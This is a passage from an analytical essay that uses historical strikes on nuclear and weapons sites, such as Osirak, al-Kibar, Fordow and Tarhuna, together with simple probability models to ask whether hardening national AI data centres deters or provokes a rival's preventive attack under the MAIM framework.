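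Comparing Iran with Iraq and Syria therefore can't show how much of the delay was due to Iran burying its facilities. Israeli cabinet records might, if they showed that ministers rejected a strike because Fordow would survive it, rather than because they feared Hezbollah's rockets or American anger. Barak's recordings suggest that ministers had a mixture of reasons.

The best-supported effect of burial is that it changed who attacked. In 2012, Panetta had said that only the United States could destroy Fordow, and in 2025 the United States bombed it. Israel still began the attack, although it could not destroy the site alone. Former CIA director Michael Hayden had said that many American officials would see an Israeli raid on the hardened programme as an attempt to draw the United States into a war. The sequence of events in June 2025 fits his description but doesn't establish that this was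 Israel's purpose. If records showed that Israel would have attacked without expecting American help, burial would have affected its decision less than it affected the damage.

Barak correctly predicted that Israel would lose the ability to deal with Fordow alone, but he was wrong that the United States would lose it soon afterwards. The zone of immunity he described reflected the limits of Israeli weapons, and Iran was never immune to an American attack.

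### The comparison with AI projects

These events give some support to Hendrycks and Khoja, who cite American action against Iran as a precedent for MAIM. Burying the project did not keep it safe, and the attackers went ahead without being certain that they would destroy everything. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Attacking an American or Chinese AI project would be much riskier, so the strikes on Iran show little about whether either country would attempt it.

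The surviving uranium also has a rough counterpart in AI model weights, which are likewise the stored product of a large and vulnerable plant. Destroying a data centre might leave its owner with a copy of a finished model and enough smaller computers to run it, but the attack could still delay the owner from training a better one.

If the United States hardened its AI projects and China expected to lose the ability to disrupt them, China could feel more pressure to act early than Israel did in 2012. Israel could wait because a stronger ally might attack later, whereas China has no ally better able than itself to strike American data centres. But China would also fear American nuclear retaliation far more than Israel feared Iran.

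## The record of attacks on exposed and hardened sites

According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, governments have attacked nuclear sites in countries without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times since 1941, and on other occasions seriously considered it but held back. Few of these sites had protection like Fordow's. The clearest example of an enemy hurrying to bomb a bunker before it was finished is the bombing of a rocket bunker in the Second World War.

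### German rocket sites

In March 1943, German engineers began building an enormous concrete bunker at Watten, in northern France, where crews were to store V-2 rockets, fuel them and fire them at London. Allied photo interpreters could see the work but couldn't tell what it was for. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, reasoned that the Allies should destroy the building because the Germans were putting so much effort into it. A British construction expert advised attacking before the concrete had set. American bombers did so on 27 August, and the Germans gave up the idea of launching rockets from the site.

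The Watten raid fits the closing-window argument closely. The bombers could wreck the bunker in August but perhaps not six months later, and the construction itself convinced the British that the site must be important. But Britain and Germany were already at war, so the raid couldn't start one. In terms of the earlier model, the cost of attacking, *c*, was close to zero, and a government will attack almost anything it suspects when *c* is that low.

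The Germans then tried to protect the workers during construction by casting a concrete dome five metres thick in a quarry at Wizernes, near Watten, and digging the launch chambers underneath it. Allied bombers attacked repeatedly, and in July 1944 the Germans abandoned that site too, without having fired a rocket from it. From September they launched V-2s from mobile trailers, which Allied aircraft rarely caught.

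Germany moved rocket production underground after nearly 600 British bombers attacked Peenemünde, its development centre on the Baltic coast, on the night of 17 August 1943. By the end of the month, the SS was bringing concentration camp prisoners to a hill near Nordhausen, in central Germany, to turn its tunnels into a factory. Thousands of them died. The Allies never stopped production there from the air. A state company had already spent years digging most of the tunnels as a fuel store, so there was no long, visible excavation for the Allies to attack.

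Protection affected how the Allies attacked the heavy water plant at Vemork in occupied Norway, which they believed was the main chokepoint in Germany's nuclear programme. A British commando raid failed in 1942. In February 1943, Norwegian saboteurs got in and blew up the equipment, which was in a basement that bombs would have had trouble reaching. Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs that November and, by Fuhrmann's account, set production back a few months. When the Germans tried to ship the heavy water out in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it.

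### Osirak, 1981

Iraq agreed to buy the Osirak reactor from France in 1975. It stood above ground near Baghdad, surrounded by anti-aircraft guns and missiles. Israel knew a good deal about the reactor and tried sabotage first. In April 1979, Israeli agents used explosives to damage the reactor cores awaiting shipment in the French port of La Seyne-sur-Mer. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the larger of the site's two reactors in less than two minutes.

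Israel had a deadline for attacking Iraq's reactor. The Israeli government explained afterwards that the reactor would soon have been running, and that bombing it then could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Switching the reactor on would therefore have given Iraq a kind of protection, even without a bunker.

Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that the raid delayed Iraq much, although many American and Israeli officials came to regard it as a model of successful prevention. The CIA estimated that the reactor could have made 1 kilogram of plutonium a year, the Iraqis 2, the French 4 and the Israelis 8. Even a very sophisticated bomb needs about 5. Making enough for one bomb would have taken some 1,200 movements of radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool, in view of French technicians. It would also have used more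 fuel than ordinary research, and France could have stopped supplying that fuel.

After the raid, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion, according to Reiter. Saddam Hussein brought back his leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, who had been in prison since 1979, and told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israeli aggression. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the destruction of Osirak while the real work went on elsewhere.

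Braut-Hegghammer (2011) goes further in *Revisiting Osirak*, arguing from new Iraqi sources that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, and that Iraq stood on the threshold of a nuclear capability ten years later. A summary of her findings in The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War* describes the programme before the attack as drifting, with political momentum that was "inconsistent at best". Reiter, however, reports that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon, and thinks it an overstatement to say that the weapons programme began only after the attack.

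Reiter considers Jeremy Tamsett's defence of the raid the best argued. Tamsett points out that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. With Osirak gone, Iraq had to enrich uranium instead of making plutonium, and it ran into problems it couldn't solve in time. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that the new route was harder and slower. Reiter replies that Iraq would have lacked a bomb in 1991 anyway, because its scientists hadn't worked out how to build one from either material. But he also reports that Iraq had a working centrifuge by August 1990 and that Jafar expected enough uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994.

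Amos Yadlin, who flew in the raid and later ran Israeli military intelligence, has claimed that Iraq never fully resumed its programme. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* calls this "at best deeply misleading" because it ignores the programme's growth in the 1980s. That criticism is fair, but it is hard to say how much of the growth the raid caused. Iraq was fighting a long war with Iran at the time, which would have given Saddam a reason to want a bomb even if Osirak had survived.

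The raid changed how Iraq protected its work. According to Reiter, the KGB taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their plants and to hide heat sources from reconnaissance. They also learned to build walls that would blow away in an explosion and leave the frame standing, so workers could rebuild quickly.

The United States tested these methods in the 1991 Gulf War. Its bombers heavily damaged some Iraqi nuclear plants, but many bombs missed, and some sites escaped partly because the Americans didn't know they existed or where they were. Concealment protected Iraq's work fairly well from aircraft, but after the war, inspectors with the right to enter sites and ask questions found much of what had escaped.

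### Al-Kibar, 2007

Syria relied on disguise to protect the reactor it built with North Korean help at al-Kibar, in the desert near the Euphrates. The reactor was inside a plain, box-shaped building with no cooling tower. Syria put no obvious air defences around the site because they would have suggested that the building mattered. The disguise worked for years, but it left Syria with very little protection once Israel obtained photographs of the reactor taken inside the building.

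Israel asked President George W. Bush to bomb Syria's al-Kibar reactor. Bush wrote in his memoir that the Air Force could have destroyed the target "no sweat", but he refused because an unannounced attack on a sovereign country would cause "severe blowback". Israel bombed the reactor itself in September 2007, before it was operating.

Syria's secrecy probably made the attack less risky. Syria denied having a reactor, so it would have had trouble explaining a war over one, and Israel helped by saying nothing in public. Syria bulldozed the ruins and did not retaliate. Few foreign leaders condemned the raid. Syria is not known to have built another reactor, but the civil war that began in 2011 makes it impossible to tell whether Syria would have tried.

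### China, 1963 and 1964

China's nuclear plants were also exposed, but the United States did not attack them. President Kennedy was ready to consider it. William Foster, his arms control director, recalled him musing about sending "an anonymous airplane" to take out the Chinese facilities. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) shows from declassified papers that the Pentagon studied air strikes and the CIA examined sabotage. In July 1963, Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman sound out Khrushchev about joint action, but Khrushchev wasn't interested.

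That September, Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed a commando raid. Kennedy, who didn't want another Bay of Pigs, asked whether it was possible to fly 300 to 500 men as far as Baotou without losing the planes. In December, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered '64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that bombing was feasible but recommended considering nuclear weapons for the attack.

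The following April, Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, set out the case against attacking. Johnson (1964), in *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action*, assumed that American aircraft could disable the known sites without nuclear weapons. But he doubted that the United States knew about every site, and he expected a delay of four to five years at best. After that, the United States would have to decide whether to attack again in worse conditions. A lasting effect would require destroying laboratories, which look like any other building from the air, and probably killing scientists.

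He was right to doubt the target list, which named a plutonium reactor at Baotou and an unfinished enrichment plant at Lanzhou. Baotou actually made nuclear fuel components, and China was building its plutonium reactor at Jiuquan. Lanzhou had begun producing weapons-grade uranium in January 1964, three months before Johnson called it incomplete. China's first bomb, tested that October, used enriched uranium, which surprised American intelligence.

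Johnson also wrote that a public threat to bomb the plants would certainly lead China to give them air defences, making an attack much harder, and would encourage China to disperse and protect its future weapons. His paper recommended against attacking, but it made the closing-window argument that an early attack would be better than a late one, because China would soon have a stockpile that the United States would need a much larger operation to destroy.

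He reasoned that a Chinese bomb would change little in Asia because China couldn't use it without inviting its own destruction. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) describes the larger study behind the paper, which concluded that "present policies require no change", and reports that Secretary of State Dean Rusk received it well. In the earlier model, Johnson set *L* low, and when *L* is low enough, it makes no difference whether a site is exposed or the window is closing. President Lyndon Johnson (no relation) was also running for election and didn't want a confrontation.

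A few years later, as its relations with the Soviet Union also deteriorated, China began digging a plutonium plant into a mountain near Fuling. Nobody attacked this plant either, and China abandoned it unfinished in 1984.

### Yongbyon, Kahuta and Dimona

North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon was exposed too. After international inspectors found irregularities there, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a crisis followed in 1994. William Perry, the American defense secretary, later said that his government had been "prepared to risk a war" to stop the programme. But North Korea had artillery within range of Seoul, and Reiter quotes General Gary Luck's warning that if the Americans tried another Osirak, "they will be coming south". This threat of punishment was Yongbyon's main protection in 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze the site that October, and in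 2006 it tested a bomb.

In the early 1980s, Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India dropped it at the last minute. Fuhrmann attributes the decision partly to fear of international condemnation. Pakistan considered attacking Indian nuclear installations in 1984.

Israel's complex at Dimona most resembles Fordow. The plant that extracts plutonium for Israel's bombs occupies several underground floors beneath an ordinary-looking building. Israel hid it from the American inspectors who visited in the 1960s, and its layout became public only in 1986, when the technician Mordechai Vanunu described it to a British newspaper.

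Egypt had plans to bomb Dimona during the 1967 crisis. Egyptian planners probably knew little about the site's underground floors, so the floors could neither have discouraged an attack nor provoked one. Israel prevented the attack by destroying most of Egypt's air force on the ground. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona in 1991, long after Israel had acquired nuclear weapons, and missed by a wide margin. Ahram Online's *Israel wants to destroy Iran's nuclear program* reports that a more recent Iranian attack aimed at the site injured more than 100 people.

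### Statistical studies

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) examines when governments strike nuclear programmes. It covers the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. Serious consideration could mean that a leader authorized a strike that never happened, asked another country for help with one, or argued for one in private.

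They found that a country is more likely to attack, or seriously consider attacking, if it has fought the country building the bomb before, if that country is highly autocratic, and if their foreign policies diverge. The estimated coefficient for past violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. This gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size. Other researchers reran the original data and code in 2020 and got the same figures, which confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show whether the cases were well chosen.

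The study also concludes that the prospect of retaliation doesn't deter states from attacking. This is hard to reconcile with Yongbyon, or with Fuhrmann's own later explanation of why the United States did not attack China and North Korea. The discrepancy may arise partly because the study groups attacks with plans that leaders considered and dropped. A government that plans a raid and then cancels it for fear of retaliation still counts as willing to strike.

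Their companion study examined what 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 achieved. Peacetime strikes delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime strikes were less effective because attackers often missed or didn't know where the important sites were. The most effective attacks came well before the target was close to a bomb, which is also when an attack is hardest to justify under international law.

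In both studies, the factors that predict attacks describe the two governments and their history, and neither study's main findings are about burial, armour or air defence. The closest evidence on hardening concerns dispersal. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) explains that Israel succeeded in Iraq and Syria because each had concentrated its facilities in one place. This is evidence that dispersal makes strikes less effective, but it doesn't show whether seeing a rival disperse its facilities makes a government more likely to attack before the dispersal is complete.

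*Conventional Wisdom?*, a study by David Sobek, Dennis Foster and Samuel Robison covering 1945 to 2001, finds that a state's risk of being attacked rises as it gets closer to having nuclear weapons and drops sharply once it has them. The closing-window argument predicts this pattern if a finished bomb counts as protection. But a state close to a bomb is also more frightening than one that has just started, which could also explain the rising risk. The study also measures military conflict in general, not raids on nuclear plants.

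Rachel Whitlark's *All Options on the Table* (2021) argues that the beliefs leaders hold about nuclear proliferation before they take office do much to determine whether they consider force. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson faced the same Chinese nuclear programme within a year of each other and reacted very differently. If Whitlark is right, hardening a site might provoke one leader but not another, so a study that recorded hardening but ignored leaders would miss a major influence on decisions to attack.

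### A tally, including Iran

In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps counted only two peacetime strikes on nuclear facilities since 1941, both by Israel. They thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the newspapers suggested, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. The two countries exchanged missiles and air strikes twice in 2024. Monash Lens' *Israel's attack on Iran* counts Israel's June 2025 campaign as the country's third attack on an emerging nuclear programme. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) observes that Iran's ability to quickly build a bomb did not deter major attacks, and that Iran became less secure from 2023 to 2025 as that ability grew.

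| Site | Protection | What the attacker knew | Attacked? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watten, 1943 | Thick concrete, unfinished | Location, not purpose | Yes | Germans gave up launching from it |
| Rocket factory near Nordhausen, 1943–45 | Tunnels that mostly existed already | Purpose, by 1944 | Never effectively | Production continued |
| Vemork, 1942–44 | Basement and guards | A great deal | Yes, repeatedly | Delays; Germans tried to move the heavy water |
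| Osirak, 1981 | Air defences only | A great deal | Yes | Reactor destroyed; secret programme grew |
| Al-Kibar, 2007 | Disguise | A great deal, once it had photographs | Yes | Reactor destroyed; no known replacement |
| Chinese plants, 1963–64 | Distance and secrecy | Two sites, one misidentified | No | Bomb test in October 1964 |
| Yongbyon, 1994 | Threat to Seoul | A great deal | No | Temporary freeze; bomb test in 2006 |
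| Dimona, 1967 | Hidden underground plant, air defences | Probably little about the underground plant | Planned only | Israel struck Egypt first |
| Fordow, 2025 | Mountain | A great deal | Yes | Heavy damage; uranium unaccounted for |

The table is good evidence against any simple rule about whether protection prevents attack. Governments left exposed sites alone in China and North Korea, and bombed heavily protected ones at Watten and Fordow. The table also shows that protection changed how governments attacked, from the saboteurs at Vemork to the American bombers at Fordow.

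The table can't show how often hardening prevents or provokes an attack. These are famous cases, not a random sample, and nine are far too few to separate the effect of protection from that of their other differences. Two of the underground sites belonged to countries already at war or about to be. The table also leaves out any plants so well protected that no government proposed attacking them, which would be the most successful cases of hardening. Libya's underground plant at Tarhuna, which the United States threatened but never bombed, could support either side, depending on why Libya stopped work.

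### Why more cases might not settle it

Governments harden the sites they expect to be attacked, which can make hardening look dangerous even when it works. Suppose 50 of 100 projects have a rival that might attack, and hardening cuts the chance of an attack on any of them from 40% to 20%. The other 50 have no such rival. Most of the threatened projects harden, and most of the others don't.

| | Hardened | Exposed |
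|---|---|---|
| Projects with a dangerous rival | 40 projects, 8 attacks | 10 projects, 4 attacks |
| Projects without one | 5 projects, no attacks | 45 projects, no attacks |
| All projects | 45 projects, 8 attacks (18%) | 55 projects, 4 attacks (7%) |

The bottom row is misleading on its own because it suggests that hardening more than doubles the risk. Comparing projects that faced similar threats would address this, but it requires measuring how threatened each one was before it hardened. For example, Iraq hid and dispersed its plants because Israel had bombed one in 1981, and the United States later bombed many of them in a war over Kuwait. In a dataset, this would look like hardening followed by attack.

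Allies and nuclear weapons can create the opposite error. A country that has either is less likely to be attacked and may also have the money and skill to build bunkers, so the bunkers can appear to provide safety that they did little to create. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation Appendix*, try to correct for part of this error by recording which side, if any, the nuclear powers would be likely to take in a conflict over each country's programme. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 had no nuclear-armed ally willing to fight Israel for them. North Korea bordered China in 1994, and Kennedy's advisers thought that Soviet support could decide whether an attack on China escalated.

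Almost all of these cases also involve countries without nuclear weapons, whereas the AI projects that matter most are in the United States and China. The Soviet Union considered bombing Chinese nuclear facilities in 1969, after China had the bomb, but didn't. Iraq's and Iran's attacks on Dimona show that a nuclear arsenal doesn't rule out strikes on a sensitive site, but both came during wars already under way.

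The missile silos and command bunkers of the Cold War may be the nearest precedent for a great power hardening something in full view of another. The United States began excavating Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado for an air defence headquarters in 1961, and both superpowers spent years digging silos that the other could photograph from space. Neither attacked the other's construction sites, which is encouraging for a government that wants to bury a data centre. But an attack could have started a nuclear war, and the silos protected weapons that each side already expected the other to have. A rival that saw a bunker being built around a project that might produce superintelligence would have the same reason to fear retaliation, and possibly a stronger reason to attack.

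## Hardening as a signal of intent

Lord Cherwell didn't know what the Germans were building at Watten, but the effort they put into it convinced him that it mattered. A government watching a rival bury a data centre might reason the same way. In the window model, the watching government's belief that the project is dangerous stays the same during construction. But if that government takes the bunker as evidence that its rival plans a breakout (a rapid move to a dominant AI system before others can stop it), hardening could provoke an attack that the government had not previously been worried enough to launch.

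### What an expensive act can reveal

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence used education to explain how a costly act can reveal something hidden. Employers can't see how able an applicant is. Suppose a degree adds 100 to a graduate's lifetime pay, and the effort of getting one is equivalent to losing 60 in pay for an able student and 130 for a weaker one. Only able students will get degrees, so employers can treat a degree as a sign of ability even if the courses taught nothing useful. If the effort were equivalent to losing 60 for everyone, every student would get a degree and employers would learn nothing from it.

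Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, applied this reasoning to governments trying to make their threats and commitments credible. Leaders can sink costs by taking a step that is expensive up front, such as mobilizing troops. They can also tie their hands, for example by making a public commitment that voters would punish them for abandoning. In his model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, although tying their hands creates a greater risk of war.

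The cost of burying a data centre is sunk, because the builder pays for the excavation whether or not anyone attacks. But the leaders in Fearon's account of signalling want others to believe their signals, whereas a government planning a breakout would prefer to look harmless. It buries the data centre for protection and reveals its plans unintentionally.

Expensive protection reveals the builder's intent only if it is also worth much more to a government planning a breakout than to one that merely fears attack. Suppose a bunker lowers the chance of losing a project to an attack by 30 percentage points. If the project is worth 200 to a builder planning a breakout and 50 to a peaceful one, the bunker is worth 60 to the first and 15 to the second. At a price of 20, only a builder planning a breakout would want the bunker, so a rival could safely infer the plan. At a price of 10, both would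 want it, so the rival would learn nothing about the builder's intent.

A peaceful builder may also be willing to pay 20 for the bunker if it thinks an attack is likely enough. If it expected the bunker to lower its chance of loss by 60 percentage points, for example, the bunker would be worth 30 to it.

### How much a bunker should change a rival's mind

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 0.3 chance that a project is a breakout bid. It expects builders planning a breakout to harden with probability 0.8, and other builders with probability 0.3, either because they fear attack or for ordinary commercial reasons. Out of 100 such projects, it would expect the following:

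| | Breakout bids | Other projects | Share that are breakout bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened | 24 | 21 | 53% |
| Exposed | 6 | 49 | 11% |

Seeing the project harden therefore raises the rival's belief from 0.3 to 0.53. In the window model, the rival attacks a half-built bunker if its belief is above 0.375. At 0.3, attacking is worth 0.3 × 80 − 30 = −6, so the rival waits. At 0.53, attacking is worth about 13, so it attacks, even though nearly half of the hardened projects it would attack are harmless. In the earlier model, visible hardening looked safe when the rival was not very worried, but here the signal alone is enough to make such a rival attack.

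This result depends on how often harmless projects harden. If they did so with a probability above about 0.57 instead of 0.3, the rival's belief would stay below the threshold. The rival has to guess this probability because there is no record of hardened AI projects to estimate it from. A government that considers its own intentions peaceful may guess too low, because it doesn't see why anyone would need protection from it.

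### Fordow, September 2009

Iran and the Western powers argued over an inference of this kind when the enrichment plant at Fordow became public. On 21 September 2009, Iran wrote to the IAEA that it was building a new pilot plant as part of its right to safeguard sensitive facilities by means such as "passive defense systems" (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council*, 2009). Four days later, President Obama announced the discovery beside the French and British leaders in Pittsburgh and said, "The size and configuration of this facility is inconsistent with a peaceful program" (White House, *Obama, Sarkozy, and Brown on Iranian Nuclear Facility*, 2009).

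American officials explained the reasoning to reporters the same morning, in the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009). The plant was designed for about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to produce a useful amount of reactor fuel but enough to make weapons-grade uranium for a bomb or two a year. Inspectors would have noticed this at Natanz, so a secret plant was the obvious alternative. The officials said that American intelligence had been watching the site for several years, and that Iran had recently learned it was no longer secret.

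Iran replied that it had built the plant to survive an attack. According to PBS (2009), Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, said that choosing a mountain site next to a military base also saved money, because a plant anywhere else would have needed its own air defences. In a letter of 28 October, Iran told the IAEA that growing threats of military attack had led it to prepare "contingency centers" for various organizations. Iran said that Natanz was one of the threatened targets and that Fordow would keep enrichment going if Natanz was bombed.

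Burying the plant fits both accounts, so the dispute was about its size and secrecy. Obama overstated the argument from size. Fordow would have been a poor substitute for Natanz at its planned size of some 50,000 centrifuges, but it could have replaced about three-quarters of the 3,936 machines that were enriching uranium there that November. The U.S. government's *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility* also acknowledged that the site might be for centrifuge research, and said American intelligence still believed Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003.

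The secrecy was harder for Iran to explain, because rock protects centrifuges from bombs whether or not inspectors visit them. Iran could answer that anything it told inspectors might help an enemy target the site, but the timing was also hard to explain. Iran said its atomic agency had received the site in the second half of 2007, while the IAEA had satellite pictures showing construction there between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006.

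Crail (2009), in *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*, reports that Iranian officials said they had changed the number of centrifuges in each linked group to fit the available space, and offered this as proof that the tunnel was not originally meant for enrichment. Brannan (2009), in *Qom Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Site in Iran May Have Been Re-purposed*, independently concluded from satellite pictures that the site had begun as an ordinary military tunnel, one of many in Iran.

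His institute later changed its view after studying Iranian nuclear documents that Israel seized in 2018. It concluded that Iran had originally planned Fordow to make weapons-grade uranium for one or two bombs a year. Iran disputes the documents' authenticity. If they are genuine, the Western leaders were right about the site's original purpose, though the most direct evidence came nine years after their announcement.

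The threats Iran complained of were real. Common Dreams (2009) points out that Iran was under American pressure, including the sending of a second aircraft carrier group to the Persian Gulf, when it stopped observing the rule requiring early notice of new nuclear plants. But American news media reported that deployment in December 2006, after work at Fordow had resumed. New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* dismisses Iran's explanation as "disingenuous".

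Iran may have been honest about fearing an attack and still have wanted a bomb. A government that wants the option of building nuclear weapons has more reason than most to expect an attack. The two types of builder in the calculation are therefore less distinct in practice, and a builder that is truly afraid may still be dangerous.

Nobody attacked Fordow in 2009, but in November the IAEA's board passed a resolution calling on Iran to stop construction there. Twenty-five of the board's 35 members, including China and Russia, voted for it.

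### Tarhuna, 1996

Libya had already built a chemical weapons plant above ground, at Rabta. The Reagan administration exposed it in 1988, and in March 1990 Libya announced that a fire had destroyed it. Satellite pictures showed little damage. An Italian official thought Libya had started the fire itself to avoid another American raid like the one in 1986.

According to NTI's *Libya Chemical Facilities*, the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi then decided to build a replacement inside a mountain near Tarhuna, with three 450-foot (137-metre) tunnels under 100 feet of sandstone. In February 1996, CIA director John Deutch accused Libya of building the world's largest underground chemical weapons plant there. Libya said the site was for training workers on the Great Man-Made River, a project to pipe water from the southern desert to the coast.

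In April, William Perry, the American defense secretary, showed photographs of the site to President Hosni Mubarak of Egypt. When reporters asked whether the United States might use force, Perry said, "I wouldn't rule anything out or anything in" (Yemma, 1996, *U.S. Warns It May Hit Libya 'Factory'*, The Boston Globe). The site seemed too deep for ordinary bombs, so some people took this as a hint about nuclear weapons, and Perry had to explain that he would never recommend using them on such a target. In May, Gaddafi told Mubarak that the photographs were fakes.

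The crisis faded without an attack. In March 1997, John Holum, head of the American arms control agency, said that construction had halted, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Libya Said to Halt Work on Controversial Chemical Plant* (1997). A month earlier, Israeli intelligence sources had said that work had resumed and Libya was installing equipment.

In 1996 the head of American military intelligence told Congress that there was "clear evidence" against Tarhuna, a suspected chemical weapons site in Libya. In 2004, after renouncing chemical weapons, Libya declared about 23 metric tons of mustard gas, two storage sites and one inactive production plant, according to *Libya Submits Initial Chemical Weapons Declaration* (2004) by the OPCW, the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. The plant was Rabta, not Tarhuna. In Arms Control Wonk's *Tarhuna CW Facility* (2007), the arms control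 specialist Jeffrey Lewis asks whether the Americans had been wrong about the site.

But Lewis doesn't claim to have cleared Libya. Libya had imported equipment for a second plant, and that equipment was still in shipping crates when the Americans arrived to help with disarmament. It may have been meant for Rabta, where Libya declared two production lines. NTI describes more incriminating purchases, including corrosion-resistant chemical reactors and an order for a key ingredient of the nerve agent soman. It also reports that Western governments disrupted Libya's network of suppliers, which could explain why Libya never finished the plant. Libya may not have thought it had to declare a tunnel that never received its equipment.

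The purchases are better evidence of a weapons plant than the depth of the tunnels is. Gaddafi had good reason to put anything valuable underground, since American aircraft had bombed Libya ten years earlier. The Americans were probably also thinking of Rabta, where Libya had claimed to be making medicines. If they already thought a suspicious Libyan site was 70% likely to be a weapons plant, the probabilities used above would raise this only to 86%. A government's past deceptions can therefore affect how others interpret its bunkers more than the bunkers themselves do.

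### Hendrycks and Khoja on hardening as confirmation

In their September 2025 defence of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja describe a rival that ignores demands for transparency and negotiation, continues despite "intermediate escalations", and hardens its project. They argue that other states would then have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions" and could justifiably consider "sober next steps", which the essay doesn't specify.

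They don't say that a bunker alone proves hostility, and the conditions they add make a difference. Suppose 90% of hardened projects that are breakout bids refuse inspection, but only 30% of other hardened projects do. A rival that saw both the bunker and the refusal would put the chance of a breakout bid at 77%, up from 53% for the bunker alone.

But a builder that fears attack may refuse inspection for the same reason it hardens. Inspectors would learn where the power lines enter and how thick the roof is, and some of this might reach the people planning a strike. If 70% of harmless builders with bunkers also refused, the figure would be only 60%, well short of confirmation.

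The intermediate escalations further weaken the inference, because they consist of sabotage or threats of sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect such threats to make an aggressive rival spend heavily on hardening, and a peaceful builder would have much the same incentive. Suppose the threats raise the probability of hardening from 0.3 to 0.7 for harmless projects and from 0.8 to 0.9 for breakout bids. Out of 100 projects, 49 harmless ones and 27 breakout bids would now harden, so a hardened project would have a 36% chance of being a breakout bid, just below the threshold for attack. A state that overlooked the effect of its own threats would still estimate that chance at 53% and attack.

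Hendrycks and Khoja could reply that their scheme gives a peaceful builder a better option than a bunker. The builder could let inspectors in, show that it isn't attempting an intelligence recursion, and remove the reason for the threats. If inspection were easy and leaked nothing useful to an attacker, few harmless builders would refuse it, so a refusal would be strong evidence that a builder wasn't harmless. Hendrycks and colleagues propose AI systems that would examine a developer's code on site and report only whether it complied with the rules, an idea they call "speculative but increasingly plausible". Until such inspections work and both sides trust them, a refusal is weaker evidence than Hendrycks and Khoja take it to be.

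A builder that knows how rivals will interpret a bunker may also change its plans. If visible hardening invites attack, a government planning a breakout has a strong reason to hide its protection or do without it. Suppose half of the breakout builders who would have hardened openly now do one or the other. Out of 100 projects, 12 breakout bids and 21 harmless projects would then be visibly hardened, so a rival that saw a bunker would put the chance of a breakout bid at 36%, again just below the threshold. Of the projects that appear exposed, 27% would be breakout bids, up from 11%.

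This wouldn't last either. Once the rival stopped attacking visible bunkers, builders planning a breakout could safely build them again. If harmless projects still harden 30% of the time, the rival is indifferent about attacking when 42% of breakout builders harden openly, and it attacks when more do. But harmless builders would also see that bunkers attract attacks, and some would leave their projects exposed even though they would rather protect them.

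Real governments may not reason this carefully. Fearon calls it a puzzle that the logic that rules out bluffing in his model doesn't operate in every real case.

### Leaving a project exposed as reassurance

If hardening a project makes a rival more suspicious, leaving it exposed should make the rival less suspicious. In the table above, exposure lowers the rival's belief from 30% to 11%. This would support Hendrycks and Khoja's case for keeping rival projects "visible and vulnerable".

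But leaving a site exposed reassures a rival only if a builder planning a breakout would probably have hardened it. Burying a frontier data centre is currently so slow and expensive that almost nobody would do it, whatever they intended. If only 5% of breakout bids and 1% of other projects had bunkers, a rival who put the chance of a breakout bid at 30% would lower it only to 29% on seeing an unprotected site. Exposure would be stronger evidence of a builder's intentions if protection were cheap and the builder still declined it.

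A builder may also feel safe for reasons unrelated to peaceful plans. The United States could leave a breakout project unhardened because it trusted its nuclear weapons to deter a strike. China would then learn that Washington was confident, which would do little to reassure it.

A rival also has to know that the exposed site is the important one. Inspectors had regular access to Natanz, and American officials thought this was why Iran would want a second plant elsewhere. After Fordow came to light, the IAEA said the disclosure reduced its confidence that Iran had no other undeclared plants. Iran answered that there were none under construction or in operation. An open site can therefore reassure a rival only to the extent that the rival believes there are no hidden ones. Hidden sites may be easier to rule out with AI than with centrifuges while frontier training needs enormous buildings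 with rows of rooftop chillers, but harder if developers learn to spread the work over many ordinary sites.

Exposure is also easy to reverse, since a builder that leaves its data centre unprotected this year can start fortifying it next year. In Fearon's terms, the builder has neither sunk a cost nor tied its hands. A public promise not to fortify would be a stronger signal, because breaking it would be visible and embarrassing. But a government might accept that embarrassment if it expected a successful breakout to make it dominant.

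## Telling defensive protection from preparation for breakout

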